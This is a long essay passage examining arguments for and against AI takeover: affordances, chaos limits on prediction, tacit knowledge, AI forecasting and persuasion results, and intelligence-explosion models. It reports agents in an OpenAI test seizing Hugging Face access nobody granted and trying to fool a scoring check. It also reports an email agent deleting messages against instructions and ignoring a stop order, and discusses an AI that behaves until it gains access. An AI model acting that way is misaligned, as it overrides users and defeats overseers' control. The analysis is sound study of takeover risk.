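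In this literature, a system's affordances are the things its position allows it to do, such as hold money, sign contracts or operate machines. People's affordances are very unequal. Grace points out that a person's power depends on whether others employ, pay and listen to them, and on whether they are a citizen or a president. The same would apply to an AI. If it can't own property or vote, and its wages go to its owner, it may do brilliant work for years without becoming more powerful.

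A superintelligent AI would also have trouble getting people to trust it. An employer who can't tell what an AI wants has a reason to prefer a human or a simpler tool, even if the AI would have behaved perfectly. Grace imagines a world in which AI systems pursue various goals with little success because everyone is suspicious of them. But they are very persuasive, and they tell people that they are an oppressed minority. The danger in that world is that people will give them power out of sympathy.

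Narayanan and Kapoor think organisations will gradually expand what AI systems are allowed to do, trusting a system with important decisions only after it has shown that it can handle unimportant ones. They describe a robot sent to buy paperclips as quickly as possible. If it breaks traffic laws or steals the paperclips, its owner will shut it down and redesign it long before anyone lets it run a factory. They also recommend the computer security rule of least privilege, which is to give each system only the access it needs for its job.

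This should work well against systems that are incompetent or take orders too literally, but less well against one that understands the tests and behaves until it has enough access, as Fuchs did. Narayanan and Kapoor know this, and consider deception an engineering problem that developers can deal with through testing and monitoring. The AI Futures Project thinks they are preparing for the wrong kind of opponent. Ordinary security measures are good enough against ordinary criminals, but even the CIA, with its excellent computer security, must worry that some of its employees are Russian spies.

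The lack of legal rights may also be a smaller obstacle than it appears, because an AI can use somebody else's. In 2024, the investor Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot that the researcher Andy Ayrey had set up to post on social media. Later that year, the bot began promoting a joke cryptocurrency, admirers sent it some, and the holdings in its name were soon worth millions of dollars. Truth Terminal had no legal right to own anything, so Ayrey looked after the money. The bot was far from superintelligent, and people gave it money because they found it funny.

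The main reply to the argument from affordances is that people are already giving AI systems access voluntarily, and faster than Narayanan and Kapoor expected. Their essay relied partly on fields such as criminal justice and hospital care, where institutions still made most predictions about individuals with decades-old statistical methods. The AI Futures Project replied that they had looked at the most cautious users, when the boldest ones determine how quickly AI is adopted. Hospitals may take years to approve a tool for predicting sepsis, but in one study 76% of doctors were already using ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions, mostly without involving the hospital. A survey of government employees found that 51% used AI at least several times a week.

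Those figures date from 2025 or earlier, and they mostly cover people asking for advice. A doctor who reads a chatbot's suggestion and then decides what to do has given it influence but no authority. In 2026, many people went further and let AI act for them. OpenClaw, a free program by the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger, connects a language model to its user's email, calendar, files and messaging accounts and lets the model use them. It became very popular in January and February, although security researchers warned that an attacker could take control of it by sending a malicious message.

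One of its users was Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta. In February, she asked her agent to suggest what to delete from her inbox, but to do nothing until she approved. It started deleting her emails and continued after she told it from her phone to stop, so she had to run to the computer to shut it down. She had first tried the agent on a less important inbox, where it had worked well. This was the kind of gradual trial that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, but it didn't reveal the problem. Still, she stopped the agent, and the damage was small.

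Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because much of it is secret and armed forces face unusual pressures. The AI Futures Project, however, counts the military among the three users that matter most, along with governments and the AI companies themselves. The two sides therefore disagree least about hospitals and banks, where Narayanan and Kapoor have good evidence for caution. Their evidence doesn't cover the institutions that would matter most in a takeover.

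In February 2026, the US Defense Department demanded that Anthropic allow every lawful use of its model Claude, which the department was already running on classified networks. Anthropic refused to lift its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, and President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. A government can evidently take away an AI system's access for its own reasons, however capable the system is. But the Defense Department was a customer pressing for fewer restrictions, and the order gave it six months to phase Claude out.

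The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July started with the computers and tools that OpenAI had given them for a test, and used these to get more, including access to Hugging Face's systems that nobody had granted them. Losing their remaining access ended the attack, so they did depend on resources that other people controlled, but that dependence limited them only after those people had noticed and acted.

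## What no amount of intelligence can predict or work out alone

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to fool a check that apparently didn't exist. They couldn't have discovered this by thinking harder, because the information was in a scoring program they couldn't read.

The fourth premise of the takeover argument is that an AI can get what it needs to know mostly by thinking. Ball rejects this premise in *2023*, an essay from 2026 named after the year he formed his views. He defines intelligence as the ability to extract patterns from data, and strongly suspects that within ten years people will build machines that are better at this than they are. But he says intelligence isn't knowledge. Aristotle was surely more intelligent than Ball, yet Ball would beat him in a biology exam. Ball also doubts that a child with an IQ of 1,000, raised by Aristotle, would have gone on to invent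 all of modern science.

An AI may fail to find something out because small errors ruin its predictions, because it has to wait for an experiment to finish, or because the knowledge exists only in people's heads and habits. Extra intelligence helps much more with some of these obstacles than with others.

### Chaos and the prediction horizon

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that this puts a ceiling on some abilities that no amount of intelligence can raise. Suppose you measure the state of a system with an error of δ. After a time *t*, the error in your prediction is about δe^(λ*t*), where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate at which errors grow. If the largest error you can tolerate is Δ, your prediction remains useful for a time

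*T* = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

*Complexity Characterization of Dynamical Systems Through Predictability* points out that the initial error has only a weak effect on this horizon, because the dependence is logarithmic. Measuring a thousand times more precisely adds ln(1,000)/λ, or about 6.9/λ, however long the horizon already was. This is roughly the time errors take to double ten times. *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024) gives the meteorologist Edward Lorenz's estimate that errors in forecasting large storm systems double about every three days. At that rate, a thousandfold improvement in measurement adds about 30 days to a forecast, and a millionfold improvement adds only about 60.

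*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* works through a smaller example, in which a ball bounces between three discs of radius 2 cm, set 5 cm apart. Each bounce multiplies any error in the ball's path by at least five. An error the width of an atom, 10^−10 metres, grows to 2.4 cm after 12 bounces, which can be enough for the ball to miss the next disc. Nobody can place a ball more precisely than that, so even a superintelligence couldn't predict where it will go next. A player whose initial error is a thousand times larger loses track of the ball only four or five bounces sooner.

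The atmosphere may be even less predictable than the formula implies. The review *Predictability* calls the formula "too naive to be of actual relevance" for realistic systems, partly because errors don't grow at one constant rate. Errors in small eddies grow much faster than errors in whole storms. Palmer imagines a weather model that is accurate for seven days. Halving the size of its grid squares adds three and a half days, halving them again adds less than two, and so on. Even after infinitely many halvings, the forecast would reach only 14 days.

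Recent work with AI suggests that the limit could be further away. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) took GraphCast, an AI weather model, and worked backwards from the weather of 2020 to find the starting conditions that would have forecast it best. Across 732 forecasts, this cut the error at ten days by an average of 86%. In 61 longer runs, the forecasts kept some skill for 33 days. But Vonich and Hakim knew the outcome when they chose the starting conditions, and they leave open whether a real forecaster could find such conditions in time. The same conditions reduced errors in a second AI model by only 21% at best, so part of the improvement probably came from compensating for GraphCast's faults.

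AI weather models may also miss the butterfly effect, in which a tiny disturbance eventually changes the weather everywhere. Selz and Craig's *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* reports that in conventional simulations such disturbances affect the whole planet after about two weeks. Palmer describes an earlier test in which Selz and Craig made the initial error a thousand times smaller. The small errors then grew quickly in the conventional models but not in the AI model. A long forecast from a model with this fault is weak evidence about the real atmosphere.

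Chaos rules out the more extravagant stories about superintelligence. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) gives the example of an AI that says something to its keeper, slightly changing the keeper's tone of voice with the next person and starting a chain of events that ends in hostile nanofactories. No intelligence could predict such a chain. An AI also couldn't manipulate someone by running an exact copy of their brain, if AI Impacts is right that chaos in the neurons would make the copy diverge from the original within about a second. But people predict one another fairly well without simulating neurons, and an AI could do the same.

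Controlling a system is often much easier than predicting it. Professional pinball players catch the ball with the flippers and send it up ramps where its path is predictable. A commenter on the pinball essay reports that the best can play for days without losing a ball. A good planner can likewise choose plans that don't depend on anything unpredictable, as one reader of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* objected. For example, people build roofs without forecasting the next thirty years of rain.

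To control something, a system must keep watching and correcting it. A fast enough system can hold an unstable plasma inside a fusion reactor, but only until somebody disconnects it. An AI trying to steer a person or a government would need repeated contact with them, and each contact would give somebody another chance to notice the attempt.

### Waiting for the world

Ball asks readers to imagine a dry planet that is about to get rain, and a superintelligence that must predict from a map exactly where every river, lake and ocean will be in 50 years. He thinks no calculation could produce the answer faster than the process itself unfolds. The scientist Stephen Wolfram calls this computational irreducibility, meaning that the only way to learn how some processes turn out is to go through every step. Unlike chaos, which limits forecasts because measurements are imperfect, irreducibility would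 rule out a shortcut even with perfect measurements.

The example weakens the takeover argument less than it seems to, because Ball insists on exact locations. The map would already show which valleys were likely to have rivers, which would be enough to decide where to build a city.

His point about experiments matters more. Scientists learn about complicated things such as cells mostly by testing ideas, and businesses learn about markets in much the same way. These tests take time and money. Einstein completed general relativity in 1915, but astronomers had to wait until May 1919 for a solar eclipse during which they could measure how the sun bends starlight. A more intelligent Einstein might have finished the theory sooner, but he couldn't have made the eclipse happen any earlier.

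Moderna settled the design of its covid vaccine in January 2020, within two days of receiving the virus's genetic sequence. American regulators authorised the vaccine eleven months later, after a trial with about 30,000 people. An AI that produced the design instantly would have shortened the roughly 340 days from sequence to authorisation by at most two.

A commenter on the pinball essay argues that if people can design a vaccine in two days, it seems rash to bet that no level of intelligence could design a deadly virus. Much of the eleven months went on testing whether the vaccine was safe and effective, and somebody making a weapon doesn't have to satisfy a regulator. Another commenter replies that the designer would still need a great many laboratory experiments. A virus that kills too quickly dies out before it can spread, and one with a built-in delay would tend to lose the delay as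 it mutated. Working in secret would make the experiments harder.

Ball accepts that automated laboratories could speed up research by running thousands of experiments at once, and he has promoted them in government policy. Suppose a project needs 1,000 experiments that each take a week because cells have to grow. Running them one at a time takes 19 years. A laboratory that runs 50 at once finishes in 20 weeks, and if the AI chooses experiments well enough to need only 200, the laboratory finishes in four weeks. But the project can't take less than a week, because intelligence doesn't make the cells grow faster.

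Sometimes existing data contain an answer that nobody has managed to extract. Finding a protein's shape by experiment could take months or years. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, can predict most shapes accurately within hours. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that a superintelligence would get far more out of existing observations than people do. But AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 shapes that biologists had determined over half a century. Its success isn't evidence of what an AI could do in a field where nobody has collected the data, and it gives little support to their guess about deciphering DNA in a week.

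### Knowledge that nobody has written down

In 1945, the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that a central planner could never run an economy well, because much of the necessary knowledge is scattered among millions of people. A shopkeeper knows which customers pay late, and a foreman knows which machine jams in wet weather. Ball applies Hayek's argument to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. Taiwanese law forbids publishing some of the company's knowledge. Other parts can't be written down, and no single employee knows all of it.

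The sociologist Harry Collins found good evidence for this kind of knowledge in the early 1970s, when he studied British laboratories trying to build a new type of laser. Scientific journals had described the device, but nobody in his study got one working from written sources alone. Everyone who succeeded had been in contact with someone who had already built one.

An organisation's methods may work for reasons that nobody there knows. American weapons plants made a secret material called Fogbank until the end of the 1980s. When the government needed more of it to refurbish old warheads, it found few records, and almost all the experts had left. Engineers built a new plant and followed the original process, but the material came out wrong. They eventually discovered that the process depended on an impurity in the original ingredients, which modern methods removed. The earlier workers had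 never realised that the impurity mattered, so an AI wouldn't have learned this from reading every page in the archive.

But people acquire unwritten knowledge by working alongside those who have it, and an AI could too. If TSMC let AI systems watch its machines and advise its engineers for several years, those systems might come to know more about the company as a whole than any employee does. Dispersed knowledge is mainly an obstacle to outsiders, such as a newly escaped AI or a rival company, and much less of one to a system that already works inside thousands of firms.

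### Does a takeover require so much knowledge?

Ball concludes that a misaligned AI would fail to take over the world even if nobody had set up safeguards against it. It would need capital, it would have to uncover secrets and deal with complex systems it couldn't predict, and it would keep running into procedures that involve human oversight. He relies on the combination of these obstacles rather than on any one of them. He still expects people to misuse AI, perhaps catastrophically.

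The number of steps in a plan matters a great deal if the AI has only one way to do each step. A plan with ten independent steps, each with a 50% chance of success, works about once in a thousand attempts. If the AI has five independent ways to do each step, each with a 50% chance of success, it completes a step with a probability of 1 − 0.5^5, or about 97%, and the whole plan with a probability of about 73%. For Ball to be right, either most of the alternatives must fail for the same reason, or the failures must alert somebody who can stop the AI. It seems plausible that failures would alert somebody if the system is still weak and has few places to hide.

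A reader who replied under Ball's essay objects that he demands far more of an AI than a takeover would require, since nobody needs to predict the course of every river to take over the world. In the AI 2027 scenario, AI systems win through ordinary politics, industrial construction and biological weapons. Humans already run an economy and build the very complicated machines that print advanced chips, despite chaos, slow experiments and scattered knowledge. An AI that could do every job could do these things too, so the reader thinks Ball should say which jobs AI will never learn.

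The same obstacles also hinder humans. One commenter on the pinball essay argues that an AI doesn't need to beat physics, only humans, who can't predict next month's weather either. These obstacles didn't stop Cortés from conquering the Aztecs, even though he knew far less about Mexico than they did.

This is a good answer to the claim that takeover is impossible, but it describes a gradual takeover. An AI that wins by doing every job needs robots, factories and years in which people keep expanding its role, and they could see much of that happening. Ball says he would support a ban on AI development if he thought a system could go from today's knowledge to fully working molecular machines almost overnight. His critic doesn't try to show that it could. They disagree about whether AI could eventually take over, but the case for an immediate ban depends more on how suddenly it could do so.

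Ball's own picture of the future also complicates his argument. He imagines a later version of Claude so deeply embedded in American infrastructure and large organisations that people struggle to picture life without it. That system would already have the money, inside knowledge and place in official procedures that he expects a hostile AI to lack. He admits that nobody knows how much harder alignment would become in that world.

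### Where thinking was the bottleneck

AI Impacts, the research group that Grace co-founded, uses three games to explain headroom. Almost anyone can learn to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so no machine can do better. In chess, even world champions fall far short of the best possible play, and computers have long been better than they are. In pinball, nobody can plan more than a few bounces ahead, so a human planner is close to the limit despite being bad at the task.

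Pure mathematics has turned out to be like chess. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. This algebraic counterpart of the P ≠ NP conjecture had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers, whose definitions differ only in some plus and minus signs. A computer can find the determinant with a manageable number of additions and multiplications, but the proofs show that the number needed for the permanent grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the grid. Both proofs come with versions that the program Lean can check.

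Mathematicians needed only the right ideas for such a proof, not a new measurement or anybody's permission. The result is strong evidence that AI can go well beyond people where thinking was the bottleneck, but it doesn't show whether the same systems could raise money, keep a conspiracy secret or get a factory built.

In *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026), Microsoft AI describes a study in which its system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians diagnosed simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. Doctors could evidently improve a lot even with fairly ordinary patients.

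But the system still had to order the tests. Although it was much better at using the information, it couldn't have deduced a blood result without a blood sample. The simulation also left out practical obstacles, such as waiting three days for bacteria to grow in a dish or persuading a frightened patient to have a biopsy. The study measured correct diagnoses, so it doesn't show whether patients would recover faster, let alone whether an AI could get a hospital to do something its managers opposed.

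### Forecasting

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI can hardly improve on human performance at some tasks that matter for power. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially teams of people using simple automated tools. They argue that such events are partly random and that good forecasters are already close to the limit of how accurate forecasts can be.

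The usual measure of a forecast shows what they mean. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Low scores are better. If the event's true probability is *p*, a forecast of *q* gets an average score of

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*p* − *q*)²

The forecaster can do nothing about the first part. For an event with a 70% probability, a perfect forecaster scores 0.21 on average, and one who says 60% scores 0.22. The difference is small, but it might still be worth a lot of money. Someone who pays 60 cents for a contract with a 70% chance of paying a dollar makes an average profit of 17%, at least until other traders catch up.

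*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the latest in a series of contests between AI forecasting bots and professional forecasters on the website Metaculus. The table gives the average score per question of a team of top bots relative to the professionals. A negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bots' score | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
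| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April to June 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

In summer 2026, ten professionals faced a team of the best ten bots from a field of 274. Chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one between the two teams' scores about 94% of the time. Four of the professionals did better than every individual bot. Because these contests are noisy, the true gap could be quite different from the measured one. For the gap in the first contest in the table, *AI Forecasting in 2026* gives a 95% confidence interval from −21.8 to −0.7.

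The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records at prediction. The institute found no statistically significant difference between the superforecasters and a system from the company Cassi AI (*p* = 0.41), and it considers the results more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI systems have kept improving. Good Judgment has a stake in the question because it sells human forecasts, but the two-year-old baseline is a real weakness.

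*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by 11 August. For some questions, the forecasters were given the current prediction-market price, which reflects traders' estimate of the probability. Of the forecasters with enough results to judge, 442 did worse than the price, and none clearly beat it after a correction for the number of comparisons. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that there is little room to improve on the forecasts of a well-informed crowd.

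AI has also done well in open competition. An AI from the company Preseen came third, behind two humans, in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, which had about fifty questions. An AI was leading the summer cup on 20 August, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville, who works with Preseen, had written a year earlier that the best models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

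Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far, because AI has caught up with the best forecasters but hasn't clearly passed them. *AI is Not Normal Technology* lists their claims about forecasting and persuasion among predictions that had failed or soon would, which was premature in the case of forecasting. But the bots closed nearly all of a large gap between mid-2025 and spring 2026, and a single season with almost no gap can't show that they have stopped improving. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander treats whether AI will pass the best forecasters as a test of whether the human level is special. He expects to have a good idea of the answer within a year and a decisive answer within two.

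Even if forecasting accuracy plateaued at the human level, that limit would apply only to forecasters with similar information. A commenter on the pinball essay observes that a coin toss is less random to a robot with a high-speed camera than to someone betting on it. An AI that could read a government's private messages would probably predict that government's decisions better than any professional who relied on newspapers.

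### Persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. They complain that most experiments test something easier. In one set of tests, researchers asked people only whether they believed a claim, or whether they would give a £20 bonus to charity, and people often give money to charity without an AI persuading them.

The large experiments since then have much the same limitation. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, writing in *Science* in 2025, had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss 707 political issues with 19 language models. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive. The methods that worked best led the models to make more factual claims, but also made those claims less accurate. But people give up nothing when they change their answer to a survey question about a political issue.

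Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues came closer to the original prediction in a 2025 experiment with 1,242 Americans. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, while a persuader tried to steer them towards a right or wrong one. The persuader was either another participant, who earned a bonus for succeeding, or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. People followed the AI's suggestions about eight percentage points more often than the human's, and its wrong suggestions cost them money. However, the human persuaders had no special training, and deceiving someone about a quiz question is much easier than getting them to do something they can see is bad for them. AI already seems better than an ordinary person at changing minds, but we can't tell from these experiments how it compares with a skilled recruiter or confidence trickster.

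Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, doubt that greater intelligence would make an AI much more persuasive. They give the example of trying to get a bone from a dog, where a person's large advantage in intelligence helps little. That may be true of the average target, but in Yudkowsky's scenario the AI needs only one person to mix the vials that arrive by post. If one person in a million would cooperate, an AI that approached a hundred million people would find a hundred volunteers, though it would also alarm a great many of the others.

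### Long-range strategy

The two computer scientists' main argument, published in 2022, is that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns in long-range planning. A sophisticated weather model predicts tomorrow's weather much better than a simple one, but for a month ahead, neither is much better than the historical average. The scientists think business and politics work the same way, because many people who are hard to predict keep reacting to one another.

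Barak and Edelman imagine a firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, competing with a firm run entirely by AI. The human can follow an adviser's plan, such as selling a product at a loss to gain market share, if the reasons for it are clear. The all-AI firm would have a great advantage only if plans too complicated to explain, like a chess computer's sacrifice of its queen, worked in the real world. Barak and Edelman see little or no evidence that they would work.

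Barak and Edelman also point to the Swedish conscription tests, in which doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, compared with 0.85 for the heads of firms with at least 250 employees and 0.6 for mayors. Yet the heads of those firms earned three times as much as the doctors. Barak and Edelman take this as a sign that long-range decisions depend less on intelligence. AI Impacts replies that firms may accept slightly less intelligence in exchange for other qualities, such as charisma, which would produce the same figures. An AI might have both high intelligence and those other qualities.

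AI Impacts also thinks the argument shows only that a superintelligence's advantage in strategy would be smaller than people expect, not that it would be close to zero. One reader of Barak and Edelman's essay points out that they have to rule out every brilliant strategy, because an AI needs only one that works.

The argument also assumes that gaining great power requires a long-range strategy. The East India Company's founders had no plan to govern India. Their successors came to govern it through a long series of decisions, most of them made by people who expected results within a few years.

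## How the speed of AI progress changes the argument

The fifth premise of the takeover argument is that a superintelligence would get so far ahead that no rival could check it. The East India Company traded for a century and a half before it conquered Bengal, and its French and Dutch competitors could watch it throughout. Rapid AI progress alone wouldn't put one system beyond the reach of its rivals. If every developer's AI improved a thousandfold in the same year, the world would change enormously, but no developer would pull ahead of the others.

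### A feedback loop can speed up or fade

In the 1960s, the mathematician I. J. Good gave the usual reason to expect very fast AI progress. He argued that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also be better than them at designing machines. It could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, until human intelligence was "left far behind". Philosophers call this an intelligence explosion, or a singularity.

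*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes a loop in which AI improves AI software from loops in which it improves chip technology or helps produce more chips. A chip factory takes years to build, but a company can try a better training method as soon as someone writes the code. Arguments for a sudden takeoff therefore mostly concern software.

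A feedback loop doesn't guarantee an explosion. Interest in a savings account earns interest too, yet the balance usually grows slowly. Better AI gets through more research in a day, but it also uses up the easy discoveries, so each improvement takes more research than the last.

A simple model shows when the first effect wins. Let *r* be the number of times software doubles in efficiency when the total amount of research done so far doubles. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If AI does all the research, each new doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the one before, but the work goes twice as fast. So each doubling takes

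2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the previous one. If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings (roughly a thousandfold improvement) take this long:

| *r* | Time for each doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Twice as long as the last | 512 years |
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 27 years |
| 1 | The same | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 38 months |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 20 months |

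AI improves AI in every row of the table, but only the bottom two rows describe an explosion. Even there, *r* would have to fall eventually, because software efficiency must have some limit.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in 2025 that the software loop could overcome diminishing returns. They compared how fast algorithms had improved with how fast research effort had grown, and concluded that *r* could well be above 1. They think the need to train each new model from scratch, which can take months, would slow an explosion but not prevent it, because more efficient algorithms also allow shorter training runs.

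Davidson and Houlden then simulated the process with a fixed supply of chips. They varied *r* from 0.4 to 3.6, along with how much faster research would go at the start and how far software was from its limits. They estimated about a 60% chance that more than three years of progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress would. Their results range from a modest acceleration to an explosion, as expected given that their range for *r* covers nearly all of the table above.

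The historical estimates of *r* come from a period when AI companies were hiring more researchers and also buying far more chips to run experiments on. If the chips caused most of the progress, a huge increase in the number of AI researchers would achieve much less than the estimates imply, because they would all have to share the existing computers.

### Thorstad's case against an explosion

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues against the idea that AI will become several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. This would require rapid growth to continue for a long time, and he thinks advocates have not supported the growth rates they need. Intelligence that doubled every two years would still take twenty years to grow a thousandfold. But in a model that Bostrom uses, it doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold before month 18, and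 then becomes infinite.

Growth that accelerates for a while often stops accelerating. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of the same kind to the world's population. The curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, when the actual population was a little over eight billion.

Thorstad mainly argues that good ideas become harder to find. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but only because the semiconductor industry increased its research effort 18-fold. Thorstad says AIs doing research would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problem regardless of who is working on it.

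That is surely right, but the chip example supports his conclusion less well than it appears to. An 18-fold increase is about four doublings of research effort, and they produced about 21 doublings in the number of transistors, so *r* was about 5. If chips could design and manufacture their successors unaided, that would be high enough for a very fast explosion. Ideas can therefore become much harder to find without stopping the loop. But chips can't manufacture their successors unaided, and we have no comparably long record for AI software.

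Thorstad also argues that one obstacle can hold up the whole process, as Amdahl's law implies. Better hardware needs mines, factories and power stations, and some transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom. These physical limits are a strong objection to a sudden explosion in hardware. They matter less for software, although AI researchers will still need chips to test their ideas.

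Thorstad's last objection is that intelligence grows more slowly than the quantities people usually measure. The best chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would say computers had become 33 million times as intelligent. He cites Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power produced only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding and weather prediction.

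However, the chess result depends on the scale used to measure skill. Each additional 400 Elo points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so when the rating rises linearly, the odds rise exponentially. Intelligence has no natural unit that would settle which description is right, so someone who predicts that AI will become a thousand times more intelligent should say what it will be able to do.

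Thorstad criticises Bostrom and the philosopher David Chalmers for relying on too little evidence. Chalmers argued that small differences between designers can produce large differences in what they design. His example was Turing, who helped invent the computer, while an average person would have invented nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when many easy discoveries remained. Bostrom assumed that hardware had improved rapidly under a roughly constant research effort, but that effort had increased 18-fold.

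### How fast AI was improving in 2026

Thorstad invited his opponents to produce a measure of AI performance that consistently grows exponentially. A reasonable candidate now is METR's estimate of the length of task an AI model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. According to *METR Time Horizons*, this length originally seemed to double every seven months, or grow about 3.3-fold a year. For more recent models, it doubled about every three and a half months, or grew roughly tenfold a year.

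These figures don't show whether AI is causing the acceleration. Anthropic has tried to measure AI's contribution. In September 2026, using ratings from its own models, the company estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, argues that automation can greatly increase a company's output of code without speeding up its research by the same factor, though not all his colleagues agree with him. If programming used to take half of a project's time, then by Amdahl's law even instant code can at most double the pace. A participant in the discussion of Kwa's argument describes testing product ideas more quickly but finding good ones about as often as before.

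To estimate the overall effect, METR staff worked at Anthropic for more than eleven weeks from August to October 2026, interviewing employees and examining internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the main findings. METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

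If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the work as a whole would finish only 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). For METR's guess to be right, AI must also have sped up the work that people lead. That is plausible, but outsiders can't check it easily. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

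Outsiders can examine the trend in benchmark scores. On an index that combines many tests, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but the figure drops to 1.4 if METR includes models from all developers. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist suggests a simple explanation for Anthropic's speedup that has little to do with automated research. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length before answering, and no coding agent was good enough then to explain the change. Anthropic had a similar speedup about a year later, and nostalgebraist observes that the industry's best scores didn't accelerate twice, so Anthropic may just have adopted the same training methods later.

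More dramatic figures come from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's data on how badly 13 models predict a sample of OpenAI's own code that they haven't seen. This error, on a logarithmic scale, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. If the logarithms are natural, the probability that a model typically gives to the correct next piece of text used to rise by about 2% a year and now rises by about 17%.

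LessWrong user gw (*gw's Shortform*, 2026) thinks publicly known events can explain most of the change. OpenAI had trouble scaling up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, its president, described the model that ended this period as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If so, the graph bends sharply partly because the preceding years were slow.

Pretraining is also only one stage of training, and this error doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve scientific problems and write code, according to Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Two broader indexes of capability show no similar break in their trends, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR hypothesizes that this is because models differ in how well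 they use additional output when working on a problem.

AI is probably helping to accelerate AI research, but that isn't enough to show that an explosion has begun. Going from no AI help to a great deal of it would speed up research even if *r* were 0.7, but the pace would then fade as the remaining discoveries became harder. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasises that METR observed no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop the acceleration. This is worrying, but the observation covers about a year, and Thorstad's objection to Chalmers applies here too.

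Even so, forecasters have reacted strongly to METR's assessment. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, a figure later raised to about 75%. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines. Five days after METR published its assessment, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that if METR was right, the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario.

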